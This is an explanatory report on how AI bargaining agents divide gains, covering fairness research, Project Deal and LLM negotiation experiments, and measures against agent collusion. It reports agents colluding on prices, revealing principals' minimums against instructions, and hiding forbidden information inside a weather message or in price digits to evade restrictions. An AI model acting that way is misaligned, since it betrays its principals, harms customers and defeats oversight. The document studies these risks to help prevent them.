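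The trade between Ana and Ben could be tested in a similar way. The same agent would buy for both of them, sometimes from one dealer and sometimes from two dealers who can't communicate. A higher price for Ben can fund Ana's discount only when they share a dealer. If Ben pays more when they share a dealer, but not when both clients' fees are the same, the agent is probably accepting a higher price for him to get a lower one for her.

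Smaller effects take more sales to detect. If prices typically vary by about $10 from one sale to the next, a dozen sales in each version would probably reveal a $12 difference like the one in the table. Reliably detecting a $3 difference would take about 175 in each.

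## Fair shares in human bargaining and in bargaining theory

The bicycle examples so far assume that loyal agents settle on $80, which splits the surplus equally, but two loyal agents could also agree on $65 or $95. Economists have studied how people divide a surplus and have proposed rules for dividing it fairly. Whether machines that bargain for people should follow the same norms is a separate question.

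### What people offer and refuse

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to a single offer. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment on the ultimatum game, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

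Later experiments found similar behaviour. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% of the sum, with 16% of offers refused. Proposers offered a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several such analyses. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are for a tenth or less. The lowest offer responders would accept averages 27%, well below the average offer of 41.5%.

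In the ultimatum game, a proposer can earn more by making a generous offer. Students refuse an offer of 20% about half the time, so a proposer who offers 20% keeps only 40% of the money on average. A proposer who offers half keeps 50% if the responder accepts. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, students typically give away 20% to 30% on average, and the most common choice is to give nothing. Much of the generosity in the ultimatum game therefore seems to come from fear of refusal.

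These norms also vary between cultures. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues had 564 pairs of people play the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with at least a day's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of South America to 57% in the Indonesian village of Lamalera. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. An AI agent designed to copy human norms of fairness would therefore have to copy those of a particular group.

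### Two models of fairness

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, explain such behaviour by assuming that people care about both their own payoff and their relative share of the total. If a person receives *y* out of a total of *c*, the relative share is *σ* = *y*/*c*, and the person's satisfaction is a function *v*(*y*, *σ*). More money is better, but for any given amount of money, a person bargaining with one other is happiest with a share of one-half. A simple version is

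*v* = *y* − *b*(*σ* − ½)²,

where *b* measures how much the person dislikes unequal shares. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, which the model treats as equal shares, so *v* is zero.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, instead use the difference between the two payoffs. A person who receives *x* while the other receives *z* has a satisfaction of

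*U* = *x* − *α* · max(*z* − *x*, 0) − *β* · max(*x* − *z*, 0).

Here *α* measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and *β* how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is no larger than *α* and lies between 0 and 1. Fehr and Schmidt consider *β* = 1 implausible because a person would then throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

Suppose the bicycle's seller names a final price of $92, and the buyer, who knows the seller's limit, has an *α* of 0.5. She would gain $8 and the seller $32, so her satisfaction is 8 − 0.5 × 24 = −4, and she refuses. She would accept any price up to $90. In general, the smallest share a responder accepts is *α*/(1 + 2*α*).

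In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average *α* of 0.467 and an average *β* of 0.331. With that *α*, a responder would accept offers of 24% or more, fairly close to the 27% that Schank and Miller report. In this model, fairness alone leads a proposer to offer half only if *β* is above 0.5. A proposer with the average *β* would offer just enough to avoid a refusal, which fits the low giving in the dictator game.

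The two models make different predictions about larger sums. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the buyer with an *α* of 0.5 insists on 25% of any surplus, so she would refuse $90 out of $400. In the simple version of Bolton and Ockenfels' model, a buyer with a *b* of 160 also insists on 25% of $40, but she would accept about $29 out of $400, or 7%. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people refuse less often when the sum is larger, which favours the second prediction. But Henrich and colleagues report that some people still turn down 20% of $400.

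Neither model accounts for what the proposer could have offered instead. In the experiments in *Fairness overrides reputation*, responders refused an 8–2 split most often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, and much less often when the proposer's only alternative was to take everything. People also tend to accept low offers more readily from a computer than from a person who profits from them, so a human buyer might tolerate a price from a machine that she would resent if the machine's owner offered it.

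Competition weakens fairness norms. Suppose two buyers each value the bicycle at $100. One thinks $80 is fair, but she can't get an equal split by refusing to bid more, because the other buyer can take the bicycle for $81. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under some competitive conditions, one purely selfish player can lead others who care a lot about fairness to act selfishly too. Human fairness norms are therefore more relevant to agents haggling in pairs than to pricing agents in a market with many sellers.

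### Rules for dividing the surplus

The simplest rule gives both sides the same gain, which puts the price of the bicycle at $80. In 1950, John Nash proposed a rule that instead maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. At a price of *p*, that product is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*), which is also largest at $80.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most that side could gain from any deal the other would accept. Without further restrictions, the seller and the buyer could each gain at most $40, so the price is again $80.

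The rules part when the law caps the price at $70. The Nash product is still rising at $70, so Nash's rule chooses $70. Equal gains are no longer possible, but $70 comes closest. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the seller's largest possible gain is now $10 and the buyer's is still $40, so the price must satisfy

(*p* − 60)/10 = (100 − *p*)/40,

which gives $68. The seller gains $8 and the buyer $32, and each gets 80% of their maximum.

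| Rule | No cap | Cap of $90 | Cap of $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, or as close as possible | $80 | $80 | $70 |
| Nash | $80 | $80 | $70 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $80 | $77.14 | $68 |

Nash assumes that ruling out other deals should make no difference if the chosen deal is still available. The parties would have agreed on $80 anyway, so the $90 cap should change nothing. Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can answer that the cap removes only deals that favoured the seller, so the seller has less to hope for and should settle for less.

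Nash's rule can also differ from equal gains without a cap, because Nash measured gains by how much they matter to each person rather than in dollars. Suppose the buyer is poor and the first few dollars she saves matter most. If the value of a gain to her is its square root, a gain of $40 is worth only twice as much to her as a gain of $10. Nash's rule then sets the price at $86.67 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at $84.72. She gets less than the seller because losing the deal would hurt her more.

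Many people would consider this backwards. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) describes a need principle, which gives the larger share to the party with the greater need, and an equity principle, which divides gains in proportion to what each side has put in. The poor buyer could appeal to need, and a seller who spent a weekend repairing the bicycle could appeal to equity.

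Disagreement about the rule can prevent a sale. With a cap of $70, an agent that insists on Nash's price and one that insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's would lose a $40 surplus because their prices differ by $2. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) is about this kind of failure, in which agents are willing to cooperate but apply different norms.

### When the limits are private

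All of these rules require knowing both sides' limits. In everyday bargaining, people usually have private information about how much there is to divide, as Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*. Bargainers often judge fairness by the offers instead, even though offers can be misleading.

Suppose the seller asks for $95, the buyer offers $85 and they meet midway at $90. Their equal concessions of $5 look fair, but how they split the surplus depends on their limits. If the seller would accept no less than $60 and the buyer would pay no more than $100, the seller gets 75% of the surplus. If the seller's limit were $84 instead, the same offers and price would give the seller only 37.5%. Someone who read every message between the agents couldn't tell which side had done better without knowing the limits.

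Both principals could instead give their limits to a neutral program, as in Cognizant's prototype, which normally sets the price halfway between them. But this rewards lying. A seller who claims a limit of $80 instead of $60 raises the price from $80 to $90. If the buyer also claims that she can pay no more than $70, the program finds no acceptable price and the sale falls through. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private and a sale may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

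### Whose shares count

In a sale between agents, fair shares could mean fair gains for the principals, fair fees for the operators or fair scores for the agents themselves. These can conflict. If both operators earn a 5% commission and the price is $95.24, their fees are equal, but the buyer gains nothing.

The principals' shares should count, because the bicycle and the money belong to them. The operators are selling a service, so they are entitled to their agreed fees but not to a fair portion of the surplus. The calculation should still include those fees. If each principal pays a flat fee of $4 on an $80 sale, both gain $16 after fees, and comparing only those gains would leave out the fifth of the surplus that went to the operators.

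When two models play the ultimatum game for points in an experiment, their own shares matter, but an agent selling a bicycle keeps none of the money. Even if AI systems had interests of their own, a higher price for the bicycle wouldn't obviously serve those interests. So a person who refuses an unfair price of $92 gives up her own gain of $8, while an agent that refuses it gives up its principal's.

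The refusal might still be what the principal wants. The buyer with an *α* of 0.5 would rather have no bicycle than pay $92, and a seller might want to give a neighbour a good price. A loyal agent should follow these wishes, so it needs to know how its principal feels about fairness as well as her limit. A firm refusal can also be a good tactic, because a seller who expects it may make a better offer.

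### Should an agent be fair to the other side?

It is harder to say what an agent should do when its principal only wants the best price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) describes the principal as entrusting the agent with the authority to bind her, private information and a stake in the outcome. One argument for pressing only for her is that she didn't entrust the agent with these for the other side's benefit. Another is that the other side can have its own agent.

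An agent that tries to be fair may also get the split wrong, because it doesn't know the other side's limit. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100. The seller's agent wants an equal split but guesses that the buyer's limit is $80, so it asks for $70. The buyer accepts, and the seller gets $10 of the $40 surplus, or 25%.

This case is weaker when the other side is poorly represented. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, stronger models got better prices from weaker opponents, so the surplus may go to whoever can afford the better agent. The other side may also be a person with no agent at all. Not knowing the fair price doesn't excuse unfair methods, because an agent can avoid inventing a rival bidder or a false deadline without knowing the buyer's limit.

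One argument for a duty to the other side is that hiring an agent to do something wrong doesn't make it permissible. If it would be wrong for the buyer to take advantage of a seller who has to pay the rent tonight, it is also wrong for her agent to do it. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that agents owe each other's principals equal shares, because most people see nothing wrong with trying to buy a used bicycle for $65 when the seller is free to refuse.

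Another argument is about scale, since one model may bargain in millions of sales. In the experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people consistently proposed fair trades although nothing rewarded them for it, perhaps because they expected the same of other people. The paper warns that repeated dealings with agents that take as much as they can might weaken this norm, and that people may bargain harder once they know that an agent gives in easily. Both are predictions rather than results, but the norm is worth protecting because it helps strangers trade without conflict.

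A single fair agent can do little about this, because a principal who only wants a good price can switch to a tougher agent. A fair agent can still be hard to exploit, though. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) reports that its agent's results changed little as opponents became stingier.

A fairness standard for all agents would stop principals from switching to a tougher one, but it could hurt customers where sellers compete. Suppose a phone case costs the shop $10 and the keenest customer would pay up to $49.50. If every shop's agent considered it fair to split the difference equally, she would pay $29.75, which is almost the monopoly price. If the shops competed on price, she would pay about $10. To prevent this harm, the standard would have to treat a rival shop's price as the most she would pay, and even that would fail if the rival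 applied the same standard.

The better arguments on both sides are compatible. An agent should press for its principal's interests, including any wish to be fair, but it shouldn't deceive the other party or exploit anyone's desperation. It should aim for equal shares only if its principal requests it or both principals agree to it.

That permission matters because agents may divide a surplus evenly even though no one chose this. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research that traces fairness in language models' bargaining to their initial training on text. Suppose a loyal agent could have bought the bicycle for $70, but the two agents settle on $80 because both have learned to split the difference. The buyer loses the same $10 she would have lost if her agent had taken a bribe to pay $80, but neither operator gains from the higher price.

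## How AI agents divide the gains from a deal

In experiments, the way language models divide the gains from a deal depends on the model, its instructions, its opponent and the side it represents. One of the most realistic experiments is Project Deal, in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of their owners.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents, which advertised goods and haggled on the company's Slack. The agents closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

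Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants learned how the markets differed and which one was real only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The four markets together produced 782 deals.

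Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, sellers got $2.68 more and buyers paid $2.45 less when Opus represented them instead of Haiku. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price differences might overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

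People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be chance. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out, so an average near 4 doesn't show that each deal was fair.

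Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often it sold an item or on the price it paid as a buyer. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which accounted for most of the difference.

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and the stakes were small. Anthropic supplied the agents on both sides but charged no fee, so it earned nothing extra from a higher price. The project didn't test whether the agents would collude. It is good evidence that a better model can get better terms without the other side noticing, but it provides little evidence about how agents would behave if their operators earned more from some deals than from others.

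### When a better model doesn't win

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that a stronger model doesn't always get the larger share of the gains. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate 9,840 supply contracts, each specifying a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer's agent knew how much demand to expect.

When both agents ran on the same model, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Two copies of a model may therefore consistently favour one side, even though they are equally capable.

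Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer received 37.9% of the surplus, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini received 35.2%. But when companies' best models sold to one another, Alibaba's kept only 27% and Google's kept 48%. A firm could therefore choose a very capable model and still get a poor share, particularly if it tested the model only as a buyer and then used it as a seller.

The shares depended most on how patient each agent was prompted to be. An agent can more easily refuse an offer if it is told that delay does it little harm, while an opponent that expects delay to hurt it has a reason to give in. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu could attribute to their design. A principal can choose the setting freely, so someone who urgently needs a sale can still send a patient agent.

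Instructions to be aggressive made little difference in Project Deal, possibly because they mostly concerned the style of bargaining. Liang and Xu instead changed the stated cost of waiting and told both agents about it. In their experiment, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini also rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when they allowed only numerical offers, without conversation.

### Language models in the ultimatum game

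In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model for an offer and, separately, for the smallest share worth accepting. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
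| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% on average. Some of these models offered much less, and others offered more than half. Most of the models were small or already old in January 2026, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. The range is more informative, because it shows that training on human writing doesn't reliably produce offers like people's.

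Offers also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person in the same position. A test in which a model plays for its own points may therefore be a poor guide to how it will bargain for a principal. Four of the six models also offered smaller shares when the sum was larger.

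The stated reason for a model's generous offer was often to avoid refusal, but that may not be what produced the offer. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training the models to be helpful assistants made them too generous, but they didn't test this.

Prompts can also make models behave more like people. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles modelled on survey respondents offered an average of 41 points out of 100 in the ultimatum game and often refused low offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models refused unfair offers more often after a prompt designed to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper adds that the models may have learned these effects from their training data, since the game is widely studied. An agent that offers 40% in this game might also divide the gains differently in an ordinary sale.

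A newer model also made offers close to human ones in a multi-round bargaining game. In Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 78 people in a Japanese laboratory bargained over 100 points, either with one another or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each additional round multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

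If both players cared only about points, the first would offer the second 16 of the 100 points. In the final stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100, which are worth 60 to that player one stage earlier. The second player's counteroffer would therefore have to give the first player 60, leaving 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to the second player at the start, so the second player should accept 16 straight away.

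GPT-5.4 instead offered 40 points in 253 of the 260 games in which it moved first. When it moved second, it refused 41 of the 260 offers that people made. In all but one of those cases, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had refused. On average it asked for about 42 points, worth about 17 after the delay. People who refused an offer also usually made counteroffers that would have left them with less.

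There is less evidence on whether agents move towards equal splits with experience. GPT-5.4 couldn't have done so in this experiment because it had no memory between games. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people negotiating a price settled at $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' limits. Language-model agents for buyers opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and several sellers' agents revealed that minimum against their instructions.

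### How people treat a machine's offers

People may bargain differently when they know the other side is a machine, and the machine's principal may get less as a result. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured this loss with 2,234 people who played in groups of three. Any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The researchers labelled some players "Human" and others "AI", although all were people.

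In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Other players left those labelled AI out of more agreements, but most of the earnings gap came from the smaller shares they received when included. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, and it didn't shrink noticeably over ten rounds.

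Since people made all the decisions, differences in skill can't explain the gap. But the experiment doesn't show whether players thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less.

Two other experiments found smaller reductions. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who kept the money. People offered about 6% less when they knew that ChatGPT would decide whether to accept. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4.

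When Dvorak and colleagues didn't tell people whether ChatGPT or the other person was deciding, people treated their partner much as they treated a person. An operator could therefore get better offers for its clients by hiding that its agent is a machine, at the expense of the people who bargain with the agent.

The evidence is more mixed on how people respond to offers from a machine. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* cites earlier research in which people refused unfair offers less often when they believed a computer had made them. But Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, the lowest offer people would accept was slightly higher when it came from ChatGPT, at 4.17 points rather than 4.12. Fu and colleagues found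 that people accepted 85.3% of unequal offers from other people and 86.0% of those from GPT-5.4.

Some of the disagreement may depend on who benefits from the machine's earnings. Refusing a computer's unfair offer punishes nobody if no person receives what the computer earns. In another version of Fu and colleagues' game, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay, and people accepted 97.6% of its unequal offers. The researchers suggest that people didn't want to hurt the other participant. But the researchers had told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they expected to benefit themselves. The person who stood to gain from the offer also hadn't chosen it, unlike a seller who uses a machine to demand a high price.

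The public seems to accept refusing offers from a machine that acts for someone else. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States and paid them for correctly guessing how most others would judge a decision. Respondents considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from such a machine than to refuse the same offer from a person. They considered it no less appropriate for a machine to refuse an offer than for a person.

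Some people give up expected earnings to avoid bargaining with a machine. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 people in which responders chose between a human opponent, a human with AI advice and an AI system acting alone for a person. Most chose a human, and they wanted more money to reach a deal with the AI acting alone. The great majority of those who expected to earn the most from that AI still avoided it. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now use such systems daily might be less reluctant.

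### Whether fairness protects a weaker opponent

Agents that tend to divide gains fairly could protect people whose own agents bargain badly. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent reveals that she would pay $100. A seller's agent that seeks the highest price would hold out for close to $100, while one that aims for equal gains would still sell at $80.

GPT-5.4 offered 40 points to opponents who in theory should have accepted 16, which is some evidence for this protection. But those opponents were people, who often refuse low offers, so a selfish agent might also have offered 40. A better test would use an opponent that accepts almost anything, as GPT-5 mini said it would.

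Project Deal gives less reason for optimism, because Opus got better prices than Haiku when selling the same people's belongings. One sale shows that agents can use the language of fairness without dividing the surplus equally. An Opus agent advertised for a bicycle on a buyer's behalf and said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent, also Opus, asked $75 for a broken folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed to "split the difference" at $65. In a different market, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

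Splitting the difference rewards the agent with the more ambitious opening offer. If the buyer offers $50, the halfway price is $65 when the seller asks $80 but only $55 when the seller asks $60. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. A weak negotiator therefore needs an opponent that aims for equal gains, not just one that will meet halfway.

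### What fairness costs the principal

The cost of a generous offer depends on what the other side would have accepted. If the bicycle buyer would accept any price up to $100 but the seller's agent proposes $80 to split the gain equally, the seller gives up $20 of a possible $40 gain. If the buyer would have refused anything above $80 as unfair, the same proposal costs the seller nothing.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people, several language models and a statistical program in trading games. The language models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted. The program made more aggressive proposals, which others often refused, but it earned the most. An agent whose proposals are rarely refused may therefore be asking for too little.

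But selfish offers can cost the principal even more. When GPT-5 mini advised people bargaining with other people, it often recommended offers that most people would refuse. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that someone following its advice would have lost about 92% of the attainable gain if recipients accept a quarter of the money and refuse anything less.

It isn't clear that GPT-5.4's offers of 40 points were too generous. It kept 60 points when people accepted, which they did about 86% of the time when no one else's pay was at stake, so its opening offer earned it about 52 points on average. Leaving aside any points from later rounds, an offer of 30 would have earned more only if people had accepted it at least 74% of the time. The evidence is clearer that GPT-5.4 lost value by refusing offers. After a refusal, it nearly always asked for points that, because of the delay, were worth less than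 those it had turned down. An agent that did this for a principal would be giving up the principal's money.

A principal who cares about fairness might not mind if their agent was generous to the other side without permission. But people in Project Deal didn't notice when their agent got them worse prices, so they probably wouldn't notice this generosity either.

### Equal shares between rival sellers

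A shared idea of fairness could help competitors sustain a cartel. If the agents for two identical phone-case shops both think each shop should get half the customers, they don't need to negotiate over who gets more.

A strong enough dislike of unequal profits could replace the threat of retaliation. A shop that cuts its price from $30 to $29 earns $399 and leaves its rival with nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's fairness model, a shop with the average human dislike of being ahead (*β* = 0.33) would value that outcome at about $267, still more than the $200 from sharing the customers. With a *β* of 0.5, it would value the outcome at slightly less than $200 and would keep its price at $30, even if the rival could never respond.

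Agents find it harder to agree on equal shares when their shops' costs differ. Suppose each case costs the second shop $20 instead of $10. If each shop serves ten customers at $30, the first earns $200 and the second $100. To earn roughly equal profits, the first would serve seven customers and leave thirteen to the second. One agent might consider equal numbers of customers fair and the other equal profits.

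Some agents share sales evenly. In the auctions described on LessWrong, GPT-4o proposed that two sellers take turns winning. Sellers can also keep prices high while sharing the profits unequally, as some did in the markets studied by Bichler and colleagues and by Lee. In the vending-machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol was willing to get ahead of its partners by undercutting them.

A willingness to compromise can also work against a cartel when agents compromise with customers, as Claude sellers did in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions. Whether agents' fairness helps or harms customers depends partly on whether they are fair to customers or to their rivals.

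None of these experiments varied how much the sellers cared about equal shares, so they don't show that fairness led GPT-4o to propose taking turns. A purely selfish seller might make the same proposal, because a rival is more likely to accept half the sales than a third.

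## Preventing and detecting collusion, and who is liable for it

Governments fight human cartels with fines, rewards for informers, audits and rules about what competitors may tell each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts these measures to AI agents and discusses how agents or their owners might evade them. Researchers have tested a few of the adapted measures in simulations, but most are still proposals.

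### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest measure is to instruct the model not to collude. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), suggests that firms using language models to set prices consider adding explicit rules against collusion and testing how the model responds to different wordings.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning and two stronger measures in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Both sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and could not exchange messages. Garra first warned the agents in their prompts that someone was monitoring the market. The second measure was a penalty that reduced a seller's profit if it kept its price above the competitive level. Garra did not tell the agents about the penalty, which grew with the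 seller's past overcharges. The third measure added a seller that drew its price at random around 1.47 in every period.

Garra ran each test seven times with the profit prompt and seven times with the undercutting prompt. The collusion score is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Measure | Average price, profit prompt | Score, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Score, undercutting prompt |
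|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| Extra random seller | 1.33 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

The warning cut the score for the profit prompt by more than half, but most runs still ended above the competitive price. Replacing the profit prompt with the undercutting prompt lowered prices more than the warning did. With the warning, the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs are too few to conclude that there was none. Garra's tests also compare the two prompts under each measure, rather than comparing each measure with a baseline that had none.

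A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to choose a prompt that lowers them, so someone else would have to check its prompts. Jain and Kiran (2025) warn in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* that regulators audit code and data flows but may overlook prompts. According to Prompers and colleagues, an agent may also treat an instruction to obey the law as secondary to its main goal of profit. They recommend training agents to treat compliance as a core objective.

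Ordinary software can enforce some limits on an agent more reliably than a prompt can. A payment system can block any payment above the $100 the bicycle buyer has authorised, whatever her agent agrees to. But it can't detect that her agent agreed to $96 when a loyal agent would have paid $80.

### Fees, separate operators and certificates

Equal share-of-gain fees remove the operators' reason for a side deal over the price, but an undisclosed payment can bring that reason back, for example if a bicycle maker secretly pays the buyer's operator $5 for every sale of its brand.

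Using separate operators for the buyer and seller makes collusion harder, because the operators have to find, trust and pay each other before they can share a gain. This protection is weaker when both operators rent their agents from the same developer. According to the French competition authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If buyers and sellers chose their agents independently in those proportions, one of the three companies would supply both sides in at least 23% of sales. That company could favor one side, though it wouldn't necessarily do so.

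A regulator or marketplace could also require an agent to have a certificate before it trades. Idowu and colleagues suggest starting in simulated markets, moving on to small trials, and allowing full use only if the agent resists collusion at each stage. The tests would have to vary what the agent can see, because in Bichler and colleagues' experiments the same model set high or low prices depending on that information. They would also have to pair it with different agents. Twenty agents can meet in 210 pairings, counting each agent with a copy of itself, and changing one agent's prompt would mean retesting 20 of them. A developer might also alter a model slightly after it fails and submit it as a new one.

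### What agents can see and say

Sellers find it harder to keep prices high if they can't see one another's price cuts. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others find out. Announcements about future prices can help a cartel even before any sale. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing price increases they had not committed to.

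Rivals can also misuse a system built for customers. In the early 1990s, six US airlines published their fares through a computer system they jointly owned. As Baer (2023) told a US Senate committee, the Justice Department accused them of using it to negotiate, for instance by trading a fare change in one market for a change in another. They settled in 1994.

Hiding prices from sellers is difficult when customers need to see them. A marketplace could show sellers only delayed average prices, but a phone-case shop could send a shopping agent to check its rival's current price. Hiding prices from customers as well would remove much of the reward for undercutting, since few people would notice the cheaper shop.

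Agents can also get around restrictions on messages. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. A marketplace could make this harder by limiting messages to a price, a quantity and a delivery date. But agents might still signal through the timing of their offers or the last digits of a price, and an honest buyer's agent could no longer ask about the bicycle's brakes.

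### Mediators and new sellers

A mediator is a third party that changes the rules, payments or information in a market to get a better result. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that mediators should influence which agents people deploy, before the agents meet. In one example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gains 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the first party gains 4.62 and the second gains 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party does slightly worse, so it would not agree to the ban without compensation.

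A mediator can sometimes change agents' behaviour by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two agents must use the same message format to make a deal, and one prefers free text while the other prefers a fixed form. The mediator promises to compensate either agent if it uses free text and the other doesn't. If the compensation is large enough, each agent does best by using free text whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator owes nothing.

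These examples count only the gains of the parties that choose the agents. If those parties are the two phone-case shops, their total gain is highest when both charge $30, and a mediator that maximised it would be running a cartel. A mediator in that market would have to count customers' gains too.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing agents that run on different models, but Lee's experiments give little reason to rely on this. A new seller may help more. When Free Mobile entered the French mobile market in 2012, the three existing operators responded by launching cheaper brands, which they had previously avoided doing.

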